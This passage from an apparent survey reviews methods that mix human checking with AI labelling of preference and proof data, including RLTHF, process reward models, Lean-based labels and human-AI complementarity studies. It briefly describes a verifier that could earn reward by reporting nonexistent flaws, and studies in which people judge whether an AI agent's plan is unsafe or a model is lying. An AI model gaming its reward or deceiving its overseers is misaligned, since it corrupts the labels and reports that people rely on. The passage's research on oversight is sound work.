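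The annotators' tools included GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and other leading language models. For objective pairs, a language model had often judged each answer before the annotator saw it. The annotator made the final decision, but the check was not independent of machine judgement, and an annotator who anchored on a model's mistake could have copied it into the gold labels. The ablations also include no version in which language models used the same tools without a person, so they can't separate the person's contribution from that of the tools.

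The same problem affects a comparison of labelling methods. The people who made the gold labels could consult language models, which favours methods that use such models. On objective pairs, language models alone matched 75% of the gold labels, people without language models matched 81%, and language models guided by human labels and similar examples matched 93%.

### RLTHF: people check the doubtful pairs

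Other projects send people the pairs on which the machine label looks weakest. In 2024, Miranda and colleagues proposed a way to route each preference pair to either a human or an AI annotator. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find the doubtful pairs. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the reward model trains on these labels. The selection signal is

gap = score of the labelled winner − score of the labelled loser

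A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern the reward model has learned from the other labels, while a negative gap means the reward model gives a higher score to the answer labelled as the loser.

If labels with a gap above 3 look trustworthy, the method treats those with a gap below −3 as almost certainly wrong and reverses them without human review. People start with pairs at −3 and work upwards. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the more trustworthy machine labels, but not on doubtful labels that nobody has checked.

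Xu and colleagues applied this to a quarter of HH-RLHF and a quarter of TL;DR, a collection of summaries. People labelled about a quarter of the pairs in those parts, or 6% and 7% of the full datasets. On test pairs, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy for HH-RLHF, compared with GPT-4o's 74.7%, and 88.0% for TL;DR, compared with 78.8%. The team then used the reward model to label the full datasets and trained language models on them. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each language model's answers to those of the model before preference training.

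| Preference labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All from people | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues think RLTHF beat full human labelling because it left out noisy labels. Some of its advantage could also come from preferences that Claude and GPT-4o share, since no person judged the answers.

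How the labels were treated mattered as much as which ones were selected. Over five rounds on HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 75.7% with no human labels. With human labels but without the repetition or the removal of doubtful machine labels, it reached only 75.8%. With all three, it reached 87.7%. A few corrections had little effect when many wrong labels of the same kind stayed in the training set.

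The human labels in this test came from the datasets themselves, so the annotator was simulated. Real people might well have answered differently, since participants in Wu's study agreed with only 56% of the HH-RLHF labels they saw.

*VA-Judger* (2026), a project that compares video clips with sound, used new human labels. In a pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on only 60% of 200 pairs of similar quality, barely better than guessing, so people labelled all 9,146 such pairs. Gemini then wrote explanations, and the project kept only the 4,436 that matched the human choice and reasons. More than half of the human-labelled pairs therefore contributed no explanation to the training data, and these are probably the pairs where Gemini most needed correction.

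### Convincing wrong solutions

For maths problems, an answer key can reveal a reward model's confident mistakes, which can't be found from the model's uncertainty. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used an answer key to choose which solutions people should label. A language model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the current reward model scored them. People mostly saw the solutions that scored highest but ended in the wrong answer. They marked each step as positive, neutral or negative, and stopped at the first mistake. The project collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions this way, after a small first phase with a different procedure.

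Suppose the reward model gives one solution a 95% chance of being entirely right and another a 50% chance, and both end in the wrong answer. Selecting the least confident prediction would pick the second solution. Lightman and colleagues would choose the first, because the answer key shows that the reward model is badly wrong about it. The first also offers a larger correction, since the logarithmic loss on a wrong solution is 3.0 at 95% and 0.7 at 50%.

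*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) uses the more common approach of training several prediction heads and selecting the solutions on which their predictions are uncertain. This needs no answer key, but it misses a convincing mistake if all the heads classify it as correct.

The answer key also helped the annotators, who knew that any solution with a different final answer contained a mistake. If they found nothing wrong in such a solution, they had a reason to look again, which a checker without the key wouldn't have. They could still blame the wrong step, and the entry test required them to match only 75% of the researchers' labels.

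Lightman and colleagues estimate that this kind of selection makes labels about 2.6 times as useful as labels on random solutions. In their experiment, a large reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels for smaller ones. A fifth of the selected solutions were the most convincing of those left, whether right or wrong. The project had retrained the selecting model between rounds while collecting human labels, but in this experiment retraining was unstable and brought no improvement. The figure supports selecting solutions this way, but it doesn't measure how much human work the project saved.

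### Proofs without an answer key

Checking final answers does not work for proofs, which have no final answer to check. It also fails to catch most solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a verifier model on proofs that experts had scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier was rewarded only for giving the right score, so it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof while reporting a flaw that did not exist. Experts then judged whether the reported flaws were real, and a second model was trained on their judgements to check the verifier.

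For new proofs, the verifier model wrote several analyses, and experts reviewed the flaws it reported. Shao and colleagues found this easier than searching a proof from scratch. Later, they had the second model do the review. A proof got a low score if enough analyses reported a flaw that the second model confirmed, and full marks if none did. The remaining proofs went to experts or were left out. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. In spot checks, the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but the paper doesn't report the rate of agreement.

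Repeating the analysis helps catch flaws that the verifier model detects only some of the time. If one analysis has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 independent analyses will find it. Flaws that the model never detects still get through, and no expert sees the proof.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has experts label the proofs its verifier model is uncertain about. Many of these proofs contain errors, so a model trained only on them learns to reject too many proofs. The project corrected this imbalance by having models repair faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions. In *ProofVerifier* (2026), language models label the proofs and people audit the labels one slice of the dataset at a time. The audit took under 100 hours, less than a twelfth of the estimated time for full annotation. Labels in the slices that passed the audit matched human judgement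 94.3% of the time.

*LeanPRM* (2026) replaces the human check with Lean, a program that tests formal proofs exactly. A model writes each proof twice, in ordinary language and in Lean, and Lean's results provide labels for 152,000 steps. A small verifier model trained on these labels classified steps in a held-out set with 74.7% accuracy, compared with 60.3% after training on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues. This comparison favours the Lean labels because the held-out set came from the same project, but training on them also gave better results on three of four outside benchmarks. Lean checks only the formal version, so a step label can still be wrong if the two versions differ.

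### When people disagree

Lean cannot check labels for requests for advice, where two people may reasonably prefer different answers. If 60 of 100 people prefer answer A, a checker's decision to accept or reject the label "A is better" cannot be counted as a missed error or a false alarm. Skywork's annotators put such pairs last or discarded them. That makes the labels more consistent, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not capture minority preferences.

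A majority label gives a 60–40 split the same training target as a unanimous choice. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) criticises methods that reduce several acceptable answers to one in this way. The alternative is to train on the share itself. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% share corresponds to a score gap of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, whereas training on the majority label alone keeps widening the gap. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI judges to predict the whole spread of opinion. Measuring that spread takes many people per pair, because with ten people a 60% share has a margin of error of about 30 points.

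Some answers from labelers may not reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) separates stable preferences from weak ones that depend on how the question is asked, and from answers people give only because the task demands one. To test how firmly people hold their choices, Wu had fifty participants choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explain their choices. Four times, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. They could not see the two answers side by side again, so the result partly reflects memory. It does not show that their first choices were wrong, but it does make a written explanation weak evidence that a label is right.

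### When people cannot judge the answer

Human checkers may get a label wrong even when it has a factual answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) compared how well people and an AI judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of them and the majority vote of human raters on 80.6%, so replacing all the AI's labels with human ones would have made the dataset less accurate. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human labels for only these 15% raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so a new project should expect a slightly smaller gain.

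Giving the raters search results and quotations raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Also showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely too much on the AI. The search results and quotations stopped helping as raters gained practice.

A larger study did not reproduce the gain from selection. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, and the most common answer among three people was right on 62.5%. On 12.7% of all items, people were right and Claude was wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and source of answers. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination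 after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source.

Confidence was a weaker guide to correctness here than it was for Jain and colleagues, who had a single task and a fairly well-calibrated measure based on how often 50 runs of their AI agreed. Claude's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

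Shi and colleagues' figures also show how many labels must be wrong before checks like these help. People working unaided gave the right answer on 37% of the items that Claude got wrong, and a wrong answer on 24% of those it got right. By the formula from the running example, replacing Claude's answers with theirs improves a batch only if more than 39% of Claude's answers are wrong (0.24/(0.37 + 0.24)). When people saw up to three possible answers from Claude with reasons, the two rates fell to 21% and 16%, which raises the break-even point to 44%. People were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the suggestions may not explain the whole difference.
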